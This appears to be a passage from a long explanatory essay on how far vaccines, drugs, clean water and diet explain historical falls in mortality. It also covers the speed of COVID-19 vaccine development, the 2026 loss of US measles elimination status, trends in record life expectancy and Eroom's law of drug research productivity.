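The timing of these declines is the best evidence against the general objection that better hygiene or housing caused them. Polio collapsed after its vaccine was introduced in 1955 and measles after its vaccine in 1963, while hepatitis A fell nationwide only after its own vaccine came into use. Better living conditions would probably have reduced several of these diseases together, rather than each one after its vaccine.

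### Eleven months to a COVID-19 vaccine

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, just under 11 months later. Russia and China had approved vaccines earlier, before large trials had shown that they worked. The development time is usually compared with that of the mumps vaccine, which took about four years. Maurice Hilleman of the drug company Merck collected the mumps virus from his daughter's throat in 1963, and his vaccine was licensed in 1967.

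Earlier research saved much of the time. Work on two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had identified the spike protein on the virus's surface as the best target. By 2017 researchers had published a way to hold that protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. The vaccine delivers messenger RNA (mRNA), a set of genetic instructions from which the body makes the spike protein. Developers could therefore design a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence without growing the virus. The first volunteer received a similar vaccine, from Moderna, about nine weeks after the sequence was published.

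Companies also overlapped steps that they would normally take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third stages of testing in one trial, and British regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and governments bore much of the financial risk. Early production mainly shortened the wait between authorisation and use.

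The high incidence of COVID-19 during the pandemic sped up the vaccine trial. Among about 18,300 people given a placebo, 162 developed COVID-19, compared with 8 in a vaccinated group of similar size, an efficacy of 95 percent. The COVID-19 rate in the placebo group was about fifteen times the rate of paralytic polio among children given salt water as a placebo in the 1954 polio vaccine trial. At that polio rate, the COVID-19 placebo group would have had only about ten cases.

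| Start of the clock | Years to authorisation |
|---|---|
| Genetic sequence published, 2020 | 0.9 |
| Method for stabilizing the spike published, 2017 | 3 |
| MERS virus identified, 2012 | 8 |
| Modified mRNA that provokes less inflammation, 2005 | 15 |
| mRNA makes protein in living mice, 1990 | 30 |

If development is counted from 2017, the COVID-19 vaccine took only about a year less than the mumps vaccine, and if it is counted from any earlier year, the COVID-19 vaccine took longer. But Hilleman's mumps vaccine also relied on earlier research. Scientists had shown in 1934 that a virus causes mumps, 33 years before his vaccine, and a killed vaccine had existed in the 1940s. The shortest estimate of development time is a fair measure of how fast developers can respond to a new virus, but it excludes the time needed to invent the technology.

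There are too few comparable records for a reliable trend. Whooping cough gives one rough starting point. Scientists isolated the bacterium in 1906, and van Panhuis and colleagues date the first American vaccine to about 1914. If the record development time fell from eight years then to four in 1967, the COVID-19 vaccine was 12 years late on a linear trend and 61 years early on a logarithmic one. These estimates add little to the fact that 53 years passed without a new record.

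### Lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines

Estimates of lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines differ about eightfold. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London fitted a model of the spread of the virus to deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. In 2022 they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million when they used excess deaths instead of official COVID-19 deaths. About a fifth of the higher figure came from indirect effects, such as reduced spread and less crowded hospitals.

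John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that COVID-19 vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives worldwide by October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. They multiplied the number of people infected after vaccination by the risk of death at each age and by the vaccine's effectiveness. They left out indirect protection and assumed relatively low risks of death. Their estimate looks low because Margaux Meslé and colleagues at the World Health Organization's European office, using recorded deaths and vaccination rates, estimated 1.6 million lives saved by March 2023 in 34 countries and territories alone. The Imperial figure could be too high, because without vaccines people might have taken more precautions than the model assumes.

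Even the lowest estimate depends on the record speed of development. A vaccine that took four years would have arrived in 2024, after most people had caught the virus. But rapid development did not ensure that every country got doses quickly. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived 2021 if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of that year.

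### Later vaccines

No vaccine against a newly targeted disease appears to have matched the 2020 record for development speed. The first vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections, won approval in 2023, ten years after researchers worked out the shape of the protein the vaccines target. COVID-19 boosters adapted to the Omicron variant took about nine months to reach American patients, although the original vaccine was already in use.

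Trials can now start within days when doses already exist. In early 2025, Uganda began testing a vaccine against the Sudan strain of Ebola four days after declaring an outbreak. The international vaccine fund CEPI wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Support for mRNA vaccines has weakened in the United States, where the government cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million in August 2025.

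### The return of measles

In November 2026 the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. A country loses this status when one chain of infection continues for at least a year. CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* (2026) reported more than 5,400 cases so far that year, more than twice the 2025 total. Associated Press' *There are already more US measles cases this year than in all of 2025* (2026) reported in July that cases had already exceeded the 2025 total. Measles was spreading at the highest rate in more than 30 years, according to Associated Press' *US officially loses measles elimination status amid worst outbreak in decades* (2026).

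Reported cases are still about 99 percent below their level before the vaccine, so most of the original gain remains, but keeping it requires vaccinating each new group of children. The share of American kindergartners with both doses fell from about 95 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, which means the share without full vaccination rose by more than half. If two doses protect 97 percent of the children who receive them, the simple formula gives about 1.1 new infections per case in a group with the earlier coverage and about 1.5 with the later coverage.

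An earlier measles resurgence, in 1989–90, occurred mostly among preschool children in ethnic minority groups, of whom only 19 percent had been vaccinated, according to van Panhuis and colleagues. The national rate reached 11.2 per 100,000 in 1990, about seven times the 2026 rate so far, then fell to 0.1 by 1993.

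## How much of the historical fall in mortality came from medicine

American measles deaths had fallen by more than 90 percent before the measles vaccine arrived, and tuberculosis deaths had fallen by about three quarters before doctors had a drug for the disease. Thomas McKeown, a British physician, argued that most infectious diseases had followed this pattern and that medicine deserved little credit for the long fall in death rates. He credited better food, but later research has undermined that explanation. He was probably right that medical treatment did little to lower national death rates before the mid-1930s. But treatment may account for nearly half of the gain in American life expectancy between 1960 and 2000.

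### McKeown's process of elimination

McKeown (1976), in *The role of medicine*, used death records for England and Wales going back to 1838. He grouped causes of death by how each disease spreads and calculated each group's share of the total fall in mortality. The nineteenth-century shares below come from *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales, 1851-1910* (Hinde and Harris, 2019), and the twentieth-century shares come from *The Questionable Contribution of Medical Measures to the Decline of Mortality* (McKinlay and McKinlay, 1977).

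| Cause of death | Share of the fall, 1848–54 to 1901 | Share of the fall, 1901 to 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne infections | 44% | Nearly half |
| Infections from water and food | 33% | About a sixth |
| Other infections | 15% | About a tenth |
| Everything else | 8% | About a quarter |

McKeown then asked which explanations fitted the dates. Effective drugs and most vaccines came after the bulk of the decline. Smallpox vaccination came early enough, but it accounted for only about a twentieth of the fall in the later nineteenth century. Sewers and clean water could have reduced typhoid and diarrhoea, but he thought they could not have reduced airborne diseases. He accepted that some microbes had become less dangerous, but doubted that this could explain most of the decline. That left people's resistance to infection, which he thought had risen mainly because they ate better.

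Tuberculosis was McKeown's most important example, because its death rate had been falling for more than a century before streptomycin. Beeson (1977), in *McKeown's The Role of Medicine*, quotes McKeown's calculation that the drug reduced tuberculosis deaths by 51 percent between 1948 and 1971, but by only 3.2 percent from 1848 to 1971.

The 3.2 percent figure is a poor measure of how well the drug worked. If preventing 51 percent of the deaths expected after 1948 lowers the total since 1848 by 3.2 percent, then only about 6 percent of all the deaths expected since 1848 were expected after 1948 (3.2 ÷ 51). Even a drug that prevented every tuberculosis death from 1948 onwards would therefore have lowered the total by only about 6 percent.

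Beeson, an American physician, questioned the point of including a century in which no drug existed. He cited Walsh McDermott, who had replotted McKeown's figures for 1930 to 1970 alone and found a very sharp drop after drug treatment began. Even so, Beeson agreed that the greatest improvements in health had come from outside medical practice.

### The 3.5 percent estimate

John and Sonja McKinlay applied a similar argument to the United States. The American death rate, adjusted for age and sex, fell from 17.54 per 1,000 in 1900 to 5.39 in 1973, and 92 percent of the fall came before 1950. For each of ten infectious diseases, the McKinlays dated the first widespread use of a drug or vaccine and measured how much of the disease's decline came after that date.

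Pneumonia, for example, accounted for 11.7 percent of the total fall in mortality, and 17.2 percent of its own decline came after 1935. The most that drugs against pneumonia could have contributed was therefore

0.117 × 0.172 ≈ 2.0 percent of the total fall

Adding influenza, whooping cough, diphtheria and polio brought the total to 3.5 percent. The McKinlays considered this a generous upper limit, because it includes the whole fall in deaths from these five diseases after the chosen dates, whatever the cause. Only polio deaths had visibly departed from their earlier trend.

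But 3.5 percent is too low to be an upper limit, because it leaves out tuberculosis, whose death rate the McKinlays considered negligible by the time drugs arrived. The rate fell by another 16 per 100,000 between 1950 and 1960, about 8 percent of its decline since 1900. Since tuberculosis accounted for 16.5 percent of the total fall in mortality, counting that decade's decline would add about 1.4 percentage points.

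A bigger problem is that the ten diseases accounted for only about 40 percent of the total fall. The McKinlays gave medicine no credit for the other 60 percent, arguing that no comparable treatments existed for heart disease, cancer or stroke. But that remainder also includes deaths from diabetes and childbirth, which insulin, sulfa drugs and blood transfusion had reduced.

The McKinlays also had only nine or ten data points for each disease, too few to show a change over a few years. Jayachandran and colleagues used annual figures and found such a change in pneumonia deaths after sulfa drugs arrived.

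The measured fall in mortality also depends on how death rates are adjusted for age. The McKinlays weighted every year's death rates by the American population of 1900, which was much younger than today's, so progress among old people has little effect on the result. By this measure, mortality had fallen 69 percent by 1973. Cutler and Meara (2004), in *Changes in the Age Distribution of Mortality over the Twentieth Century*, put the fall at 67 percent by 1998, although death rates had kept declining after 1973. The smaller figure is most likely due to a different age adjustment.

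The McKinlays rejected extending an earlier trend to estimate a vaccine's effect, because a fitted line becomes unreliable beyond the data used to fit it. The warning is fair, and it applies to any estimate of how far ahead of trend a drug was. But estimating how many deaths a drug prevented requires some forecast of what would have happened otherwise. When the McKinlays concluded that a smoothly falling curve showed no effect of medicine, they assumed it would have fallen just as smoothly without medicine.

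### How the starting date changes the shares

If the American death rate from tuberculosis had kept falling at its pace from 1900 to 1940, it would have been about 22 per 100,000 in 1960. The actual rate was 6, and the difference of 16 is a rough estimate of how much drugs had lowered the rate by then. That reduction is 73 percent of the rate expected for 1960, but a much smaller share of the long decline.

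| Decline measured from | Total fall by 1960, per 100,000 | Share due to drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 188 | 9% |
| 1930 | 65 | 25% |
| 1940 | 40 | 41% |

All of these percentages describe the same 16 deaths per 100,000 that the drugs prevented. The effect can look small as 9 percent of the decline since 1900, or large as nearly three quarters of the deaths expected in 1960.

A calculation that starts too late can leave out the effect of an earlier medical success. The McKinlays' calculation starts in 1900, when smallpox vaccination had been in use for about a century and smallpox caused only 0.1 percent of American deaths, so the vaccine gets almost no credit.

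The estimate of 22 deaths per 100,000 without drugs could also be too low or too high. The decline might have slowed without drugs if better housing and isolation of patients had already prevented the cases that were easiest to prevent. Or it might have sped up as incomes rose after the war. The decline before drugs arrived isn't enough to tell which would have happened.

Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct way to divide a decline among its causes, and McKeown's method favors causes that acted early. Suppose that better food halves a death rate of 100, and a drug later halves it again, to 25. Food gets credit for 50 points of the 75-point fall and the drug for 25. If the drug had come first, it would have got credit for 50, although it would have halved each patient's risk in either case.

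### Doubtful records and missing evidence on diet

McKeown's shares depend on the causes of death that doctors wrote on death certificates. In his table, rheumatic heart disease killed 64 people per million in 1848–54 and 88 per million in 1971, an increase Beeson found hard to believe. Beeson also doubted that doctors could reliably diagnose tuberculosis before about 1920.

The historian Simon Szreter thought that McKeown had overestimated the decline of tuberculosis and other airborne diseases, and so gave sanitation too little credit. Szreter's *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline c. 1850-1914* (1986) emphasized preventive public health and local authorities' responses to crowded cities. Part of the dispute is whether doctors recorded tuberculosis deaths as bronchitis. Sumit Guha replied that doctors could tell the two apart, because tuberculosis killed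 people at different ages and was less seasonal.

Hinde and Harris recalculated the shares after making the disease categories as consistent as they could. They measured each cause's effect on life expectancy, which rose from 40.7 years in the 1850s to 49.7 in 1901–10.

| Cause of death | Years of life expectancy gained | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 2.25 | 25% |
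| Waterborne diseases and typhus | 1.56 | 17% |
| Scarlet fever | 1.19 | 13% |
| Other lung diseases | 0.58 | 6% |
| Other causes | 3.5 | 39% |

Tuberculosis still has the largest share of any named cause, as McKeown thought, but these shares also depend on the period chosen. Scarlet fever's share roughly doubles if the period runs only from the 1860s to the 1890s.

Tuberculosis declined at almost the same rate in towns and in the countryside. Towns received most of the spending on sanitation, so sewers are unlikely to explain the decline. Their effect on typhoid, which spreads through water, is harder to judge because until 1869 officials counted it together with typhus, which lice carry. The combined death rate fell by more than half between the 1860s and the 1870s, and nobody knows how much of that fall was typhoid. Jonathan Chapman, who compared towns by how much they had borrowed for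 public works, attributed about 60 percent of the decline in urban mortality to such investment.

McKeown had little direct evidence that diets had improved. He noted that farmers in England and Wales fed a population that trebled between 1700 and 1850, with few imports. This shows that food production kept up with population growth, but not that each person ate more. Robert Woods, who reworked the same death records, agreed that tuberculosis was important but found little evidence that diet was responsible. He suspected that the bacterium had become less dangerous, though he had no direct evidence for that either.

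*Public health, nutrition and the decline of mortality*, a later article on the period from 1750 to 1914, defends McKeown's view of nutrition with reservations. Colgrove (2002), in *The McKeown thesis*, judges that later research has largely discredited McKeown's conclusions. McKeown reasoned by elimination, which works only if the list of possible causes is complete and each is tested equally strictly, but he never tested diet as strictly as he tested medicine.

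Public health campaigns don't explain much of the American tuberculosis decline. The death rate fell by more than 60 percent between 1900 and 1930, while local associations distributed leaflets, cities banned spitting and states built sanatoriums to isolate patients. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* summarizes a study of more than 500 municipalities between 1900 and 1917. Opening a state sanatorium reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4 percent, and requiring doctors to report cases helped modestly, but there was little evidence that the other measures studied worked.

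### Clean water in American cities

The effect of clean water on mortality is easier to test than the effect of diet, because cities built their filtration plants in different years. Researchers can compare the change in deaths after a city's plant opened with the change in cities that had no new plant at the time. In 2005, David Cutler and Grant Miller did this for 13 cities over the years 1900 to 1936 and concluded that clean water had caused 43 percent of the fall in total mortality and 74 percent of the fall in infant mortality. Other economists cited these figures widely.

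Anderson, Charles and Rees (2018), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, studied 25 cities up to 1940 and found much smaller effects. They then reexamined Cutler and Miller's data to learn why.

| Data and method | Fall in total mortality from filtration | Fall in infant mortality from filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Original 13-city study | 15% | 35% |
| After correcting errors in the data | 12% | 12% |
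| Also using one method for city populations | 8% | – |
| Separate study of 25 cities | 1–3%, could be chance | 11–13% |

Of the 410 infant death counts in the original study, 79 were wrong. Some were slips, such as 865 deaths in Milwaukee instead of 856. A more serious mistake affected nine cities between 1910 and 1917. Cutler and Miller multiplied the number of infant deaths in each racial group by that group's share of the population, instead of applying those weights to death rates.

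The dispute over total mortality is mostly about how many people lived in each city. Until 1917 the Census Bureau estimated city populations by assuming that each city was still growing as it had between 1900 and 1910, but Detroit was growing much faster. Its 1917 death rate was 1,894 per 100,000 using the Bureau's population estimate, but 1,405 using one interpolated between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. Cutler and Miller used the Bureau's rates up to 1917 and interpolated populations afterwards, so Detroit's death rate could appear to drop by about a quarter just because the method changed.

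Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, acknowledged the transcription errors and agreed that the effect on infants was smaller. They lowered their estimate for total mortality only from 43 to 38 percent of the decline, because they kept using the Bureau's published rates. They also defended their filtration start dates. Philadelphia, for instance, opened its plants in stages between 1902 and 1909. They tried all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' dates, and every result for total mortality stayed within their original margin of error.

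That test does not solve the population problem. When populations are interpolated throughout, filtration's estimated effect is a fall of about 8 percent in total mortality, roughly a quarter of the overall 30 percent decline. In their reply, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019) also changed the statistical model and some of the dates, then added more years and cities. Filtration then explained 8 to 14 percent of the decline, and even that could be due to chance.

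The two teams published their final versions in 2022 and still disagreed. Using one population method throughout seems clearly better, so the 38 percent figure is probably too high. The evidence that filtration prevented typhoid is much stronger. Anderson and colleagues found that filtration cut typhoid deaths by nearly 40 percent, in line with earlier studies. They found no clear benefit from sewage treatment plants or stricter milk standards.

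These results cover only the years after 1900, by which time urban death rates had been falling for decades. Anderson and colleagues describe two earlier studies that found larger effects. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin examined 60 Massachusetts municipalities between 1880 and 1920. They attributed about a third of the fall in child mortality to clean water and sewers together, so it is difficult to separate the effect of each.

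Joseph Ferrie and Werner Troesken attributed 35 to 56 percent of Chicago's mortality decline between 1850 and 1925 to cleaner water, most of it from tunnels that reached unpolluted parts of Lake Michigan. Deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis fell along with typhoid deaths after the city built the tunnels. If cleaner water was the reason, McKeown was wrong to assume that sanitation could not reduce deaths from airborne diseases. But a study of one city can't easily separate the effect of cleaner water from that of other improvements there.

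### Medicine's share since 1950

The case for crediting medicine is stronger for the more recent decline in mortality, much of which came from fewer deaths from heart disease and stroke. Researchers can also estimate medicine's contribution without relying on when treatments were introduced. *Improving Health*, a 1994 article, proposed estimating how much each medical intervention adds to life expectancy and then adding up the results.

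Cutler used a similar approach for heart disease and stroke, matching the benefits found in clinical trials to the actual fall in deaths. The Incidental Economist's *To what extent is health care responsible for our longer lives?* quotes the results from a 2006 review he wrote with Angus Deaton and Adriana Lleras-Muney. American life expectancy rose by seven years between 1960 and 2000, and 70 percent of the gain came from fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease. Medical advances caused as much as two thirds of that reduction:

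7 × 0.70 × 0.67 ≈ 3.3 years

This is about 47 percent of the total gain, not counting any other disease. The estimate is near the top of the plausible range for heart disease and stroke, because it uses the review's highest figure, two thirds, and patients in ordinary care may benefit less than those in trials. The other major cause, according to the review, was the decline in smoking.

Baillie and Hawe's *Causes of Death* extended McKeown's analysis of England and Wales to 2007. It attributes almost 20 percent of the fall in mortality since 1971 to fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease, a much smaller share than in the American review, which covered a different period and measured life expectancy. Cardiovascular deaths fell even though the number of new cases rose. That suggests patients were surviving longer, although doctors may also have been diagnosing more mild cases.

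## Why record life expectancy rose in a nearly straight line

Diseases declined at different times and speeds, but the highest national life expectancy rose almost steadily. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at about 46 years, and Japanese women held it in 2019, at 87.6. Sulfa drugs, antibiotics, vaccines and heart treatments all arrived in between, but none produced an obvious jump in the record.

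### What life expectancy averages

Period life expectancy is how long a newborn would live on average if death rates at every age stayed at a given year's levels. Babies born that year will usually live longer than that, because they benefit from later progress.

Demographers calculate life expectancy with a life table, which follows an imaginary group of newborns until all have died. The table below uses invented numbers and three broad stages of life, while a real one usually has a row for each year of age.

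| Age | People alive at the start | Share who die | Deaths | Average age at death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 1 |
| 5–64 | 750 | 40% | 300 | 40 |
| 65 and over | 450 | 100% | 450 | 75 |

(250 × 1 + 300 × 40 + 450 × 75) ÷ 1,000 = 46 years

A second invented population is closer to modern Japan. Only 0.5 percent die before age five, 6 percent of the rest die before 65 (again at 40 on average), and everyone else lives to 90 on average. Life expectancy is 86.6 years. The same improvements have very different effects in the two populations.

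| Improvement | Years added, first population | Years added, second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half the risk of death before 5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Half the risk of death from 5 to 64 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Five more years for everyone who reaches 65 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

### From Sweden to Japan

In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) fitted a straight line to the highest national female life expectancy in each year from 1840 to 2000. The record rose by 0.243 years per year, or about 2.4 years a decade. The men's record rose slightly more slowly, by 0.222 years per year.

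The series uses the highest national life expectancy in each year, so it can fall, unlike the record series for superconductors. Norway and New Zealand supplied some of the values between Sweden's lead and Japan's. Eight countries have held the men's or women's record since 1950, according to *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress and the Role of Smoking* (2025), and Japanese women have led since the mid-1980s.

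Life expectancy in individual countries changed much less steadily than the record. For American women, it was about ten years below the record in 1900, less than one year below in 1950 and about five years below in 2000. In countries that are catching up, life expectancy can rise faster than the record for decades. Female life expectancy worldwide rose by 25 years between 1950 and 2023, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (2025). That is an average of 0.34 years per year, much faster than the record rose.

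Record life expectancy kept passing the limits experts predicted. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could ever reach, and concluded that life expectancy would not exceed 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Māori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921. He also explicitly assumed there would be no radical innovations, but sulfa drugs came into wide use in 1937.

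In 1990 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 further years unless researchers learned to slow ageing itself. Japanese women exceeded that limit in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel found that life expectancy had passed the limits published between 1928 and 1990 an average of five years after publication, though it had not passed a few more recent ones.

### Why single breakthroughs barely show

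To be ten years ahead of this trend, a discovery would have to raise the record by about 2.7 years in a single year (0.243 × 11). No drug in the earlier sections comes close. Sulfa drugs added an estimated 0.4 to 0.7 years to American life expectancy:

0.4 ÷ 0.243 ≈ 1.6 years of progress

0.7 ÷ 0.243 ≈ 2.9 years of progress

They also took six years to do it, from 1937 to 1943. If nothing else had improved in that time, the United States would have ended up three or four years behind a trend with this slope.

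The effect is so small partly because most diseases cause only a small share of deaths. The measles vaccine put reported cases about 145 years ahead of trend, but measles had been killing only about 440 Americans a year, while about four million were born each year. If each person saved lived another 70 years, the vaccine added 440 × 70 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 0.008 years to life expectancy, or about three days.

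People saved from one disease still face all the others. In the first life table, a child saved at age one gains 60 years on average. The gain would be 74 years if the child were sure to reach old age, but many children saved this way die before 65.

Competing risks matter even more late in life. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age. A treatment that prevented one in ten deaths at every age would therefore lower an 80-year-old's risk to what someone about 15 months younger faced without it, and add only about a year to life expectancy. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky compared the problem to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" because new diseases appear faster as people get older.

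Slow adoption spreads the gains out further. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, describe how a major innovation, such as drugs for high blood pressure, often helps the groups best placed to get it first, while others catch up later. Medical advances against heart disease and stroke may have added 3.3 years to American life expectancy between 1960 and 2000. Record life expectancy rises by that much in nearly 14 years, but these gains were spread over forty.

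Adding many contributions smooths the total as well. Suppose reductions in deaths from 100 causes contribute equally to progress on average, and each contribution varies independently from year to year by as much as its average. The total then varies by only a tenth of its average, because the relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of causes. A war or an epidemic affects many causes at once, so its effects do not cancel out.

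Before 1950, most of the increase in life expectancy came from lower death rates among the young, but the gains then shifted to older people. *Influence of Death from Circulatory Diseases on Life Expectancy at Birth* reports that falling mortality under age 15 added 2.3 years to Japanese life expectancy between 1955 and 1965 and far less afterwards, while the contribution from people aged 75 and over grew. A 65-year-old Japanese woman could expect to live another 13 years in 1950 and another 22 by about 2000.

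All this helps explain why the line has no large steps, but not why its slope stayed so similar while the sources of progress changed completely. Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2021), in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*, write that the causes of the linear rise "are not well understood". The smoothness of the line doesn't mean that breakthroughs were unimportant, because the leading country needed a gain as large as the one from sulfa drugs every two or three years to stay on it.

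### One line or several

The straight line can't extend far into the past, because it would reach a life expectancy of zero in about 1650. Before 1840, life expectancy was generally below 40 and fluctuated with famine, epidemics and war, so the line began with a large change in the rate of increase.

In *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies* (2009), Vallin and Meslé argued that the later trend in record life expectancy also has segments with different slopes. They extended the data to cover 1750 to 2005 and removed countries and years with doubtful figures. Critics had especially questioned the Norwegian figures before 1960 and the New Zealand figures before 1930, and the New Zealand series also left out the Māori population. In the cleaned data, record life expectancy rose by 0.32 years per year between 1885 and 1960 and by 0.23 after that.

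Oeppen and Vaupel's main evidence for a single line was its close fit. The line accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the record (r² = 0.992). But a high r² is weak evidence of straightness when a series rises so far. If the record had followed Vallin and Meslé's two slopes exactly from 1885 to 2000, a single straight line through it would still have had an r² of about 0.996. The record was nearly straight in the sense that it rose in every long period without a large jump, which is compatible with Vallin and Meslé's argument that the pace changed by more than a quarter.

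Smoking may explain part of the slower rise in record life expectancy since the mid-20th century. Women's record life expectancy rose by 2.2 years a decade between 1950 and 2019. After removing the estimated effect of smoking, *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress* puts the rise at 2.5 years a decade, about the same as Oeppen and Vaupel's long-run slope.

Taking the maximum across countries also makes the line smoother. When war or an epidemic lowers life expectancy in the leading country, the second-highest country becomes the record holder for that year, so the record drops only by the gap between them.

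The maximum can also rise because more countries start keeping good records. Suppose countries differ randomly around a shared average, with a standard deviation of two years. The highest of five would typically be 2.3 years above that average, and the highest of twenty 3.7 years above it. Going from five countries to twenty would therefore add 1.4 years to the record without anyone living longer, a small part of the total rise of about 40 years. Even if all 1.4 years were added between 1885 and 1960, they would raise the yearly slope by only 0.02, far too little to explain the difference between 0.32 and 0.23.

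The record also depends on which places are counted. Women's life expectancy has been higher in Hong Kong than in Japan since 2013, but Vaupel and colleagues exclude Hong Kong because it is not a country.

### Whether the rise is slowing

Japanese women's life expectancy was almost 85 in about 2000 and rose by roughly three years by 2019. At the old rate of 0.243 years per year, it would have risen by 4.6 years. The slowdown barely changes the long-run average, since the record rose by 41 years between 1840 and 2017, or 0.23 a year. Vaupel and colleagues conclude that the old trend continues. They would start any forecast by extending it, because it persisted through two world wars, the 1918 influenza and AIDS.

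Olshansky led a 2024 study that reached the opposite conclusion. It found that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by only 6.5 years on average since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Spread over the 29 years to 2019, that is 0.22 years per year, only slightly below the long-run pace of the record, so the finding is weaker evidence against the straight line than it sounds.

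Gains shrank within the period, which is better evidence for his view. Women in Hong Kong gained 2.1 years of life expectancy in 1986–1995, then 1.3 and 1.2 years in the next two decades, according to *Understanding the Increase in Life Expectancy in Hong Kong*.

Olshansky thinks ageing itself is now the main obstacle, but he calls it "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", because treatments that slow ageing might break through it. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, says in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that past data cannot show whether such treatments are possible.

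*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) examines instead cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in a particular year. In the leading countries, it rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Cohort life expectancy rose faster than period life expectancy because each generation also benefits from progress made during its lifetime.

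Most people born after 1938 are still alive, so estimates of their life expectancy depend on forecasts of their remaining death rates. Six forecasting methods gave life expectancy gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, which is 37 to 52 percent less than before. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but no group born by 2000 reaches that average in these forecasts.

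Forecasts of this kind have often been too pessimistic. Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose life expectancy they could already calculate, and several forecasts were too low. Errors of the same size would account for 13 to 79 percent of the predicted shortfall, depending on the method, so the slowdown could be much milder than forecast.

The slowdown is unlikely to vanish, though, because much of it has already happened. In Switzerland, which has often led in life expectancy, more than half of the slowdown comes from smaller gains in survival among children under five. So few of them now die that there is little left to gain, as in the second life table. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as forecast, Swiss life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 for people born before 1939.

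Others, including Jdanov and Jasilionis in a 2024 article that Andrade and colleagues cite, still expect the old pace to continue. Bonnet and colleagues' comparison of 450 regions of Western Europe between 1992 and 2019 gives them some support. In whichever region was leading at the time, women's life expectancy rose by 56 days a year in the 1990s and 48 in the 2010s, and men's gains increased. But average yearly gains across the regions fell by about half, from 72 days to 35 for women and from 100 to 55 for men, mainly because progress slowed between the ages of 55 and 74.

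This steadiness comes partly from tracking only whichever region leads at the time. The regions that led in the 1990s have since slowed, and others have overtaken them. For women, the gains were also smaller than the historical ones. Over the whole period, women in the leading region gained 49 days a year, just over half of Oeppen and Vaupel's slope. Men gained 82 days a year, almost exactly the old pace of the men's record.

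### The pandemic

COVID-19 had little effect on record life expectancy at first. Japanese women's life expectancy rose from 87.6 years in 2019 to 87.9 in 2020, then fell to 87.7 in 2021, according to *Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024).

Life expectancy fell much more in other countries. Women in England and Wales lost 1.1 years in 2020 and had regained about two thirds of that by 2022. Bulgarian women lost 3.6 years of life expectancy over two years. In Australia, life expectancy rose by 0.7 years in 2020 and fell by the same amount in 2022. These figures exaggerate the effect on people's lifespans, because period life expectancy is calculated as if one bad year's death rates were permanent.

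The pandemic also interrupted a rise in life expectancy that had already slowed. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities in the UK* (2025) dates the stall in many high-income countries to about 2012, and finds that these countries returned to the same slow improvement from 2022.

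## Drug approvals per dollar of research

Record life expectancy rose fairly steadily for more than a century, but spending on drug research grew much faster. In 2012 Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues found that the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling Moore's name backwards because the trend is the reverse of Moore's law.

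Halving every nine years for 57 years gives a fall of

2^(57 ÷ 9) ≈ 81 times

which matches the roughly 80-fold decline cited in *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of laboratory methods. Over the full sixty years to 2010, the same rate gives the hundredfold fall that Scannell reports in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

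The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, approved about 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010, so approvals per dollar fell because spending rose. By 2010 companies were spending an average of $2.17 billion per new drug, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*.

### Four proposed causes

Scannell argues that a good explanation must account for both the size of the decline and its steadiness over decades. The 2012 article proposed four causes.

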